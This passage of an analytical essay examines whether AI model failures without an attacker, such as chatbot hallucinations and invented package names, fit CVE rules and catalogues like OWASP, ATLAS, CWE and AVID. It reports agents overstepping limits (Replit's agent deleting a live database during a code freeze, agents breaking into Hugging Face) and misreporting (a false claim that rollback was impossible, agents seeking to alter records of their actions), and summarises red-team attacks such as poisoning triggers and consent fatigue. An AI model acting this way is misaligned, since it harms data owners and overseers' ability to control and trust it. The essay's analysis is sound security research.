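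NVIDIA makes one exception, for poisoned weights. If an attacker adds malicious samples to the training data, the model may misbehave whenever its input contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE ID, because the weights are a discrete file that people can track and the bad behaviour is reproducible, but it thinks checking where data and models come from will often work better. Under CVE rule 4.1.8, CNAs may also treat a product as vulnerable when someone has modified it to become malicious.

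The reasons for this exception don't depend on malice. If honest staff mislabelled a batch of images and left a classifier with the same hidden trigger, the file would be just as discrete, the behaviour would be just as reproducible, and users would need the same warning. To be consistent, NVIDIA would have to accept this case too. Its argument counts against most non-adversarial failures because they are diffuse and common to all models, not because they lack an attacker.

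### What happens if flaws in machine learning get CVE IDs

Spring and colleagues examined the opposite policy in 2020, before chatbots were common. CERT/CC, where two of them worked, had warned in a published note that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give almost any wrong answer. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors. The note had an internal CERT/CC number but no CVE ID, and Spring and colleagues considered what would follow if it got one.

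The note seemed to qualify for a CVE ID under the rules of the time. An attack could violate a policy about error rates, and some systems would surely suffer a security impact. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so one ID would cover every model trained that way. But the note's severity score was 10, the maximum, because CVSS scores assume a reasonable worst case and someone could use the algorithm in almost anything, including a car. The authors thought this probably showed a problem with CVSS. It was also unclear who would be responsible for fixing the algorithm, because no vendor owned it.

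Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts would have preferred a CWE entry to a CVE ID. They pointed out that many organisations' policies require them to fix every known CVE promptly, and the only known remedy was to put other defences around the model. The paper makes no recommendation and leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

The authors then tried giving IDs to individual trained models. Their example was a patterned T-shirt that hid its wearer from two publicly available programs that detect people in images. Here the advice could be more specific, such as using infrared cameras or enforcing a building dress code. But every trained model was open to attack by someone who knew its defences, so every release would have come with open CVE IDs. They did not see this as entirely bad, since it would warn people to think carefully before using a model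 where security mattered.

The thought experiment is better evidence of how flexible the rules are than of whether they cover failures without an adversary. All its examples are attacks, and the paper sets aside fairness, stability and similar qualities because they are not usually security questions. The rules have also become somewhat narrower since then. The 2020 version avoided a strict definition of a vulnerability and let CNAs accept a reported one that had a "negative impact". The current version has a definition and calls for a security impact, which makes it harder to argue for listing an ordinary false answer.

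Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE programme leaves out backdoored models and poisoned datasets because it has focused on vulnerabilities rather than malicious components. The company sells security products, and its claim is somewhat overstated, since rule 4.1.8 allows for at least some backdoored models. It wants the list to include more kinds of attack, so a list widened as it proposes could still exclude failures without an attacker, such as an invented refund rule.

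### What the numbering authorities do

The company that makes a product usually decides first whether a failure meets the definition. OpenAI's CNA policy (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and bypasses of its usage policies, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate AI safety channels. OpenAI still calls these excluded issues "AI model safety vulnerabilities", so it leaves them out of its CNA coverage without denying that they are vulnerabilities in some sense.

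OpenAI also generally reserves CVE IDs for software that it distributes. That policy would cover the Codex bug but exclude most faults in the models behind ChatGPT, even ordinary security faults, because those models run on OpenAI's servers. The CVE rules do not require this restriction, and they provide a tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services.

The exclusion of hallucinations is easier to defend under the rules. Rule 4.2.3 forbids refusing reports because the product uses AI, but OpenAI is excluding certain kinds of behaviour, most of which have no security impact. Some do, however. An invented package name, for example, can lead to malicious code on a programmer's computer. In such a case, OpenAI's refusal need not be final. If a CNA states in advance that it won't assign an ID to a publicly disclosed problem, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether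 the problem is a vulnerability and, if it is, direct another CNA to assign the ID.

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. According to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic may assign CVE IDs for vulnerabilities in the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Researchers can tell from this scope where to send a report about one of Anthropic's services, but not whether a model's bad behaviour counts as a vulnerability in the service.

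The CVE Program has tried to give CNAs more guidance. Zafran, a security company, dates the founding of the programme's AI working group to August 2024. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the programme's position, according to the CVE Board (2025). That month it also reported a survey of its members about which cases should get IDs, and minutes from the CVE Program (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". If specialists who chose to work on this question disagreed about specific cases, the definition is probably not enough to settle them.

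By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Board (2025) recorded that the playbook concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs that let a model file run malicious code when a program loads it. The group thought that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves, a milder form of NVIDIA's position. The Board wanted clearer guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

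One of the group's early conclusions, according to Zafran, is that a prompt injection generally should not receive a CVE ID if it only gets past a filter, but can receive one if it exposes personal data or produces some other familiar security weakness. This test depends on the consequences of the injection, and it would be simple to apply it when no attacker wrote the prompt.

The 2026 revision of the rules did not directly address model failures. The closest change was to rule 4.1.6, which covers getting past detection. The CVE Program had previously made an exception for products that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The new exceptions include detection techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and specific bugs in how a developer implemented a technique. An imperfect filter that sometimes lets a bad output through is therefore not a vulnerability for that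 reason alone. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. More than 700 people registered, and the forum produced no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

It is hard to know how many failures without an adversary are already on the CVE list. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents, some of which checked the others' work, to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 records (1.57%) related to AI. Most of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI systems. Fewer than 700 (0.52% of all records) involved attacks specific to AI.

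These figures fit NVIDIA's claim that the problems are mostly in the surrounding software, but they can't show how often CNAs list accidents, because Maugeri's system had only three categories: no connection with AI, the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. A record like the one for Codex, in which a model's own output could breach a boundary, would have to go into one of them.

### The four cases under the rules

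**The airline chatbot's false answer should not get a CVE ID.** The wrong statement about bereavement fares violated a reasonable expectation that an airline will describe its own refunds correctly, but that expectation is not a security policy. Nobody read or changed anything without permission, and the website kept working. The answer did not harm integrity either, because integrity in security means protection from unauthorised changes, and the airline's page with the correct rule was intact. If every false statement harmed integrity, rule 4.1.2 would exclude almost nothing. The case is clear enough that the advice to assign an ID when in doubt does not apply.

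**The deleted-database incident plausibly involves a vulnerability in the platform rather than the model.** The deletion harmed integrity and availability and broke an explicit rule against changes during the code freeze. The platform allowed this by giving a coding agent access to live data with little more than an instruction to prevent changes. Under Rule 4.1.3, insecure default settings should be treated as vulnerabilities, particularly if they lead to surprising security behaviour. Replit later began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which suggests that the earlier default was at least part of the problem.

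One reasonable objection is that the owner chose to give an AI agent access to the project, and under the same rule a CNA should not count well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the default settings as vulnerabilities. The decision therefore depends on Replit's defaults and how clearly it had explained them. If the agent could delete live data by default and users had little warning, a CNA could justify assigning an ID, with the tag for hosted services. The agent's tendency to ignore instructions would not need its own ID, nor would its false claim that a rollback was impossible, which is the same kind of failure as the airline chatbot's.

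**The invented package names qualify when a tool installs them without checking.** Of the four cases, this is the only one in which an attacker can exploit the model's error itself. The definition requires only that a weakness can be exploited, so the names qualify even though attackers have registered few of them so far. The security impact is clear, because the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.

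It is less obvious which product should carry the ID. A tool can use a model securely by installing only packages on a vetted list, so under rule 4.2.14 each coding agent that installs whatever the model suggests would get its own ID. The case for an ID is weaker when a chatbot only suggests a package and a person decides to install it. Models' general tendency to invent package names belongs in CWE, as a type of weakness that many products share.

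**The Hugging Face break-in involved real vulnerabilities, but the agents' disposition was probably not one of them.** The flaws in JFrog's product met both parts of the definition, regardless of who exploited them. The disposition is harder to judge, but from Hugging Face's side the agents were intruders, and an intruder is not a vulnerability in the system it enters. Similarly, rule 4.1.7 prohibits CNAs from classifying general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

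OpenAI was in a different position, because the agents were part of its own system. Their readiness to break out was a behaviour that allowed violations of OpenAI's security policy, and on a literal reading of the definition that could be enough to make it a vulnerability. This is the strongest case for listing a model's disposition, and it doesn't depend on whether the agents were adversaries. But the agents ran in an internal test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and rule 4.2.10 recommends against IDs for products that were never publicly available. That objection would not apply if a company sold an agent with the same disposition to customers. A CNA would then have to decide whether a tendency that appears in only some runs is a weakness in a product. The present rules offer little guidance on this beyond advising the CNA to assign an ID when it cannot decide.

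## How security lists for AI took in failures without an attacker

While the CVE Program was still working out how its rules apply to AI models, other security catalogues had already begun to cover failures that need no attacker. OWASP put models' mistakes on its lists alongside attacks. MITRE's ATLAS includes such mistakes only where an attacker can use them. Microsoft and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) each keep a single catalogue with separate headings for security failures and other failures.

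Most of these catalogues can be broader than CVE because they list kinds of risk rather than faults in particular products. An entry in a Top 10, for example, doesn't require anyone to make a repair within three days.

### From overreliance to misinformation

OWASP published its first Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in 2023. The ninth entry, *LLM09*, was "overreliance", meaning that people or systems trust a model's false or unsafe output without checking it. The weakness therefore lay at least partly in the users and in the design around the model. Two of the entry's four "attack scenarios" had no attacker. In one, a model plagiarises by accident, and in the other, a software team adopts insecure code that a model suggested.

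In the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the entry "misinformation". Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, describes this as a shift of focus from users' behaviour to the output. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls false but credible output "a core vulnerability" for applications that rely on language models, and treats overreliance as worsening the harm. Its example of a factual error is the Air Canada chatbot. It also describes a medical chatbot that gives patients bad advice, and states that no malicious attacker was needed. This scenario still appears under "Example Attack Scenarios", next to one in which an attacker registers invented package names.

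OWASP includes misinformation on its list because it can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. Only the breaches would clearly count as a security impact under the CVE rules. The airline chatbot's answer should not get a CVE ID, but it qualifies for OWASP's list because the airline lost a legal case over it.

OWASP changed its definition of misinformation again in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the term now means incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. This covers nearly any false answer that someone might act on. The definition works as a warning to developers, who should think about all such answers, but it would be far too broad for deciding which errors deserve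 their own public record.

### Excessive agency

OWASP's entry on "excessive agency", which has been on the list since 2023, also covers a model's mistakes. An application has excessive agency when its developers have let the model do more than its task requires. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the term "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Possible causes include an innocent but badly written prompt, a model that performs poorly, and a prompt injection.

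OWASP traces the problem to excessive functions, permissions or autonomy. A developer may give an agent a tool for reading documents that can also delete them. The agent's account may have permission to change a database that it only needs to read. The agent may be able to delete a user's files without asking first. Replit's agent seems to have had too much permission and too much autonomy, since it could delete live data without anyone's approval.

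The remedies are familiar from ordinary security work. OWASP recommends giving an agent only the tools and permissions it needs, and requiring a person to approve any action with serious consequences. It also recommends that the database or other system receiving a request check whether the agent is allowed to make it, instead of leaving that decision to the model. Logging and limits on the number of actions can reduce the damage but don't remove the problem.

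Excessive agency is easier to defend as a vulnerability than misinformation. The vulnerability is the power that developers gave to an unreliable component, and they can check and reduce that power in the application's settings. NVIDIA also thinks the defects are there, and the CVE record for OpenAI's Codex describes a similar fault. Someone could consistently deny that a hallucination is a vulnerability and still accept that excessive agency is one.

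Some other entries on the list cover accidents, although OWASP mostly explains them through attacks. Sensitive information disclosure can begin when users type private data into a model that later reveals it to other people. Unbounded consumption happens when an application doesn't adequately limit how much people or agents use the model, so an attacker can overload the service or run up its costs. But Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that an agent caught in a loop can also exhaust the budget.

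### What the incident data changed

OWASP had always ranked these risks by a vote of practitioners. For the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, the project leaders also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

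The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top by incidents. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Excessive agency, on which the vote and the incident record agreed, rose from sixth to third. Prompt injection stayed first because of the vote, and would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks only by number of incidents.

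*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the software security company Mend.io, concludes from this that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, while the most expensive failures have no attacker. The claim about practitioners is plausible, but the ranking doesn't establish the claim about expense, because a large number of incidents in a category doesn't show that they cost more. Some misinformation incidents also involve attackers, as when a criminal registers a package name that a model invented.

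The mix of databases probably affected the result too. A database of AI harms is likely to contain many false answers that caused public embarrassment, whereas a company that suffers a prompt injection may never report it. OWASP's leaders attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database. They may be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare or companies kept them quiet. The data is therefore decent evidence that harmful misinformation is common, but much weaker evidence that it is a bigger problem than prompt injection.

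The low vote for misinformation is the closest thing to a recorded objection within OWASP, but people can rank a risk low without wanting it removed. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, clearly wants it to cover failures both with and without an attacker. In a statement published by OWASP (2026), he said that people securing AI must assume it "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls on what it can do.

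Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, an outside critic, disputes the high rank of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could leave organisations less secure. His objection is to the remedy, and would apply equally whether an attacker or an honest mistake had caused the damage.

### Rogue agents

OWASP now limits its LLM list to models that serve as components in an application. It also directs readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, when a model can call tools, remember things between sessions and trigger events elsewhere. Many real systems fall under both lists.

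The last entry on the agentic list is "rogue agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) associates it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the Replit incident as its example. Under this entry, the problem at Replit is how the agent behaved with the access it had, whereas under excessive agency it would be the access itself. The entry is probably as close as OWASP comes to listing a model's disposition as a security risk.

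Replit is a doubtful example of concealment, however, because its agent may simply have been wrong about the rollback. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seven months after the list came out are a better example, since they looked for ways to alter the records of their actions.

Security companies also summarise the entry differently. Aikido describes rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned" and gives as one example an agent that deletes backups while trying to cut costs. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes them as "compromised or malicious" and compares them to insider threats.

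The choice between "misaligned" and "malicious" affects which failures the entry covers. Nobody has compromised the agent that deletes backups to save money. It is misaligned because it pursues its goal in a way its owner would not want, but calling it malicious takes a side in the dispute over whether a model can be an adversary.

Palo Alto Networks' guide gives a similarly narrow account of the entry on human-agent trust, describing attackers who exploit users' trust. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that confident explanations from agents misled human operators into approving harmful actions, which could happen without an attacker. A security team that knew the list only through the guide might not realise that either entry could cover failures without an attacker.

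### Incidents relabelled as vulnerabilities

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) went further than OWASP in *CORTEX*, a system for scoring AI risks, and tried to turn a whole incident database into a list of vulnerabilities. They report that they manually assigned more than 1,200 events from the AI Incident Database to 29 "vulnerability groups". Some of the groups are attacks, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. Others are hallucination, demographic bias, discriminatory outcomes and breaches of privacy law.

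Any event in the incident records therefore counts as evidence of a vulnerability. The mapping is also less complete than it sounds, because the paper's incident counts for its 29 groups add up to only 624.

The airline chatbot shows what this relabelling does. As an incident, it is a story about a customer, an airline and a tribunal. In CORTEX it becomes one case in a group, and at least four groups could take it:

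- "Hallucination / False Outputs", with 33 incidents
- "Toxic/Misinformation Outputs", with 66
- "Hallucination-Induced Overreliance", with 18
- "UI-Induced Overtrust", with 2, for cases in which the design of an interface makes people trust it too much

All four labels are reasonable, since the chatbot gave false information, the customer trusted it, and the airline's website presented it as a source of help. But CORTEX puts each incident in only one group, and the choice affects the score. It rates the likelihood of each vulnerability from 0 to 5 according to how common its group is, then multiplies that by an impact initially assumed to be 4 out of 5. Hallucination is in the most common quarter of groups, so its likelihood is 5 and the product is 20 out of 25. Overtrust caused by an interface would have a likelihood of 1 or 2, for a product of 4 or 8.

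CORTEX then converts the product of likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*) into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − e^(−*kLI*), where *k* controls how steeply the score rises. If the product is first scaled to run from 0 to 1 and *k* is 4, a product of 20 gives a score of about 0.96 and a product of 4 gives about 0.47. Later steps adjust the score for factors such as the setting, applicable regulations and safeguards. CORTEX also adjusts the impact using outside severity ratings. But the initial score depends heavily on the label, although Moffatt's loss was the same under all four labels.

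The relabelling can also suggest an attack that never happened. CORTEX pairs its hallucination group with "T1070", which it presents as an ATLAS technique. But ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML", and T1070 comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques used against ordinary computer systems. Anyone who followed the reference from the airline chatbot would find a description of how attackers remove the traces of an intrusion.

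### Model errors in ATLAS and CWE

ATLAS covers hallucination, but only as something an attacker can use. It splits slopsquatting into two techniques, one for finding which packages, web addresses or organisations a model tends to invent, and one for publishing something under an invented name.

ATLAS takes this narrow approach because of its purpose. The name stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, and the catalogue grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft produced in 2020 with MITRE and 11 other organisations. Defenders use ATLAS to work out what an attacker might do next. The invented refund rule would not help them with that, so they lose nothing if it is left out. The drawback is that ATLAS can record a model's tendency to invent package names only through the attacks that the tendency makes possible, even though the model's developer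 might want to correct it before anyone exploits it.

MITRE takes a different approach in CWE, its catalogue of weakness types. CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers products that use a generative model without adequately checking that its output fits the intended policy on security, content or privacy. It applies whether or not an attacker caused the bad output. A coding agent that installs any package the model suggests would have this weakness even if no attacker had ever registered a package name the model invented.

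As with excessive agency, the weakness is in the product around the model. But the entry is quite broad because it includes content policy. An airline could have a policy that its chatbot must describe refunds correctly, and failing to check the answers might then count as a weakness. The entry is more useful for the coding agent, which can check package names against a vetted list.

MITRE warns in the entry that weaknesses in AI are not yet well understood, partly because research has focused on attacks and their effects rather than on root causes. The warning is about how to describe the weakness, and MITRE does not suggest that a weakness needs an attacker.

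### Separate headings in one catalogue

AVID uses the word "vulnerability" as broadly as CORTEX does, but it labels each record with the kind of failure, using the categories security, ethics and performance. Security includes software faults and attacks that get around a model's defences. Ethics includes bias and misinformation. Performance includes poor robustness, meaning that a model does badly when its inputs change slightly.

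An AVID record lists the affected model, dataset or system and its developer, describes the problem and the stage of development at which it arises, and links to the evidence. AVID keeps reports of particular observations separate from its more general vulnerability entries. A report can include measurements, which are useful for failures that happen only some of the time. One early entry concerns gender bias in how BERT, a language model from Google, fills in missing words, which occurs without an attack.

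AVID therefore accepts evidence that a system fails in any of the three respects. A record can come under more than one heading, which suits package names invented by a model, since they are both a model failure and something an attacker can exploit. Security teams can ignore the records that don't concern them, and researchers who study bias can use the same database. Muhammad and colleagues complain that AVID does not score how serious its entries are, so it is less helpful than CVE for deciding what to fix first.

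Microsoft's taxonomy of AI agent failures separates safety from security and divides each into novel and existing failures. Novel failures occur only in agents, such as failures in communication between several agents. Existing failures, such as hallucination and bias, were already known from other AI systems but become more likely or more harmful in agents. Microsoft based this first version, from April 2025, on tests of its own agents, advice from teams across the company, and interviews with outside developers.

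One of Microsoft's examples of a safety failure is a system that gives some users worse service than others without being told to. But the safety and security headings do not neatly separate accidents from attacks, since the accidental deletion of a database at Replit would count as a security failure under Microsoft's definition.

The update of June 2026 added seven kinds of failure, and six of them are plainly attacks. As Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes them, an attacker can:

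- tamper with the plugins and other outside components that an agent uses
- redirect an agent's goal with instructions that look like part of its task
- use a compromised agent to claim permissions that it does not have
- hide instructions in images or other things on a screen that an agent reads
- plant misleading information early in a long session
- abuse the protocols that connect agents to outside tools

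The remaining addition is the disclosure of an agent's capabilities or architecture, such as the names of its tools or the structure of its hidden instructions. An agent can disclose these when someone simply asks, without a clever attack or malicious intent. But Microsoft includes this failure mainly because the details help attackers plan their next step. None of the seven additions matters mainly when no attacker is involved.

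The update draws on 12 months of work by Microsoft's red team, whose members test systems by behaving like attackers. Naturally, they mostly found new kinds of attack, which doesn't show that unprovoked failures had become rare. OWASP's newest list, published about two months later, ranked misinformation higher than before because of incident data that included a database of AI harms.

The red team succeeded most consistently at getting past the human approval that agents need for risky actions. One method was to exploit "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully. An agent that asks for permission too often could cause the same fatigue without an attacker, but red-team tests always include an attacker, so they are unlikely to show how often this happens.

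## The argument from existing reporting and repair processes

OWASP lists hallucination, but that helps an airline's misled customer only if somebody acts on the listing. The best argument for calling such failures vulnerabilities is therefore that the security field already has a process for acting on reports. Software companies employ people to read vulnerability reports, often promise an answer within a set time, and rate severity by shared rules. Coordinators such as CERT/CC pass reports between companies, and researchers who act in good faith have some legal protection. Somebody who finds that a model invents refund rules or deletes data can count on much less. If security catalogues covered these failures too, the same people could handle them under the same rules, without anyone having to build a second system from scratch.

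Several people with security experience make parts of this argument. Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, write in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is "a type of software system" and that its makers have the same duties as other software makers. In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an organiser of two public AI model testing events at the DEF CON hacker conference argues that testers always miss something before release, so a company also has to respond well to the mistakes that people find later. That seems at least as true of accidents as of attacks. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes the smallest changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, though it says that the process was mostly untested.

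The argument assumes that security's processes for reporting and repairing flaws work, that model failures have no comparable processes, and that listing model failures with security vulnerabilities would extend those processes to them. Decent evidence supports the first two assumptions, with some large exceptions. The third is doubtful because the companies that receive the reports also decide which ones to accept.

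### What the process would give to someone reporting an accident

The simplest benefit of listing these failures as vulnerabilities is that people who find them would have a named recipient for their reports. A guide by CISA and partner agencies advises suppliers to run disclosure programmes so that researchers know how to report a problem and need not fear undue legal action or retaliation. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), US civilian agencies and many federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies. A customer who gets a false answer from a chatbot can usually complain only to customer service, which may settle the complaint without telling anyone who can change the chatbot.

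A promised response time would help too. About three months after the conversation, Air Canada told Jake Moffatt it had noted the chatbot's error, and other bereaved travellers could have asked the same question in the meantime. In security, reporters can also pressure a company that stays silent. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says some publish their own advisory, and recommends that they send the company a draft first. The threat of publication could also work for a false refund rule, with less danger to the public, since the news would not help an attacker.

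Notifying several companies at once would matter most for failures that many models share, such as the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented. If a researcher told only one developer, the other developers' users would remain exposed. A coordinator could tell all the developers, as CERT/CC told dozens of organisations about rsync.

Security researchers can also earn public credit, and sometimes money through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. Payment could be especially useful for failures that happen only some of the time. One screenshot is enough to show that a model made a mistake once, but a researcher may need thousands of prompts to show that it makes the mistake in 3% of its answers.

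### What CERT/CC has learned from AI reports

Coordinators have already begun to handle reports of AI flaws. In 2023 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes it as the first of its kind. According to CMU, experts from the team and CERT/CC now review the flaw reports they receive through the FLARE-AI form.

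CERT/CC's experience suggests that the process is harder to transfer than the argument implies. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC later extended it to AI. It finds that new vendors are often unprepared for reports from outsiders. Some are too young or small to have a response team. Others know their own field well but have not thought through what happens when they connect a product to a network. The process surprises many vendors, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief.

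AI adds difficulties of its own. Analysts can see a model's inputs and outputs, but often neither they nor the model's developers can tell why it produced a given output. A company may have built its product around another company's model that it can't inspect or easily replace. CVE and similar databases are also biased towards traditional computer systems because they have always tracked those, and CERT/CC expects this bias to last for some time. Most fundamentally, CERT/CC says it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean for AI.

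These problems affect reports of attacks as well as accidents, so CERT/CC will have to deal with them whatever the catalogues cover. CERT/CC also observes that some of the unprepared vendors have strong skills in safety engineering but little experience of security. Such a vendor could probably handle a report of an accidental failure quite well, provided the report reached its safety engineers.

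A bigger worry is that the people who receive vulnerability reports may not have time for more of them. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote that the software projects he works on faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models (quoted in Walton, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) says that the early reports were mostly worthless but became markedly better a few months into 2026. Better reports waste less time, but someone still has to read each one and fix what it describes.

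Model failures could add many more reports. Anyone who uses a chatbot for an afternoon can probably find a false answer, whereas finding a memory overflow takes skill or a good tool. A security team that accepted every report of a model failure would soon have less time for bugs like those in rsync. To filter them, the team would need a threshold, such as a minimum harm or failure rate, but the existing severity rules do not set one for harms outside security.

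### What 264 AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence on how companies treat these reports. The researchers selected 264 companies, including model developers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building AI, from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

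The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Bug bounties were run by 40%, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. So more than a third of these companies had no security reporting process that could be extended to model failures. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies, although about half of the model developers did.

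Piao and colleagues then counted how often those policies declared each kind of problem eligible or ineligible:

| Problem named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

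These numbers are small, and a company whose policy does not mention AI may still accept a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but fixed a bug that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Even so, it is fairly clear that companies readily accept an AI problem when it breaks a familiar security rule, and are much less willing to when their policy describes it as something the model says.

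The absence of an attacker does not explain the pattern. Jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its restrictions, has to be done on purpose, yet companies excluded it in 8 of 11 cases. Of the companies that explained why they excluded AI problems, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, four said the risk was low, and two said they could not patch it. Amazon, for example, saw "no clear application security impact" in hallucinations. Google objected that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

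A broader taxonomy would not resolve most of these objections. If a company refuses reports of false answers because it can't reproduce them, listing false answers as vulnerabilities won't make them easier to reproduce. Listing could help reporters rebut the claim that the behaviour is expected, since they could cite a recognised catalogue as some authority for calling it a defect.

Bug bounty platforms provide a partial test of whether creating an official category for AI failures leads companies to accept reports of them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounties for other companies, added OWASP's Top 10 for language models to the categories reporters can choose from. Piao and colleagues found 49 companies that used such platforms but had not updated their own policies to cover AI. A researcher could therefore file a report under an official AI category without knowing whether the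 company, which still made the decision, would consider it. People who report hallucinations to OpenAI similarly depend on the company's decision, but they know in advance that its policy is to refuse CVE IDs for hallucinations.

### How the policies compare with recorded harm

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 events in the AI Incident Database, up to the end of 2024, that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the events, AI failures and limitations 25%, and misinformation 15%. Almost all the misinformation events involved false or misleading statements. Model theft and adversarial examples together made up less than 10%, though companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave them a lot of attention.

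The gap is widest for harmful content. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of events, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of them as vulnerabilities. OpenAI appeared in 26% of the misinformation events, more than any other company, and its policy placed such problems strictly out of scope. OpenAI argued that they are not standalone vulnerabilities and that solving them usually takes substantial research.

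Many of these events had no attacker, so the comparison supports the claim that there is no proper way to report unprovoked failures, but it can't show how large the gap is. The incident database depends heavily on news coverage, so it probably over-represents embarrassing answers relative to less visible security failures, as OWASP's incident data may have done. Companies may also deal with harmful output through internal testing that outsiders never see.

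The policies also came late. Researchers were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and the incident records for these companies begin around 2012. Tripadvisor's disclosure policy was the first to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded the company's AI product. Asana, which makes work management software, followed in 2020 by accepting reports of prompt injection. At least twenty companies updated their AI terms in 2024. Some of the changes covered more than attacks, including new rewards for reports of bias, so companies can widen their policies without waiting for CVE.

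Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these failures through dedicated safety channels and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm, but they do not conclude that companies should call the failures vulnerabilities. They also suggest that a company building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say which model it uses. At present, a researcher who finds a fault in such a product may not know whom to tell.

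### Legal protection for people who test models

The most concrete support for inclusion comes from the law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Many companies also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. But these protections often depend on whether the work counts as "security" research. IBM (2025), for instance, protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who tests a hiring model for racial bias might reasonably wonder whether they are covered.

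Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. They added that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. A ban can end a project even without a lawsuit. Bugcrowd notes that a company's terms of service may also prohibit automated data collection. This could especially hinder tests of bias or unreliability, because a researcher usually needs many answers to measure either.

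US copyright law may only appear to draw the same line. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. In October 2024 it renewed one for security research and rejected one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI (Federal Register, 2024). The researchers who proposed the rejected exemption wanted to study harmful outputs from generative models, such as biased or sexually explicit material. Opponents said the proposal was too broad and premature, and that its supporters had not shown which technical measures they would need to get around.

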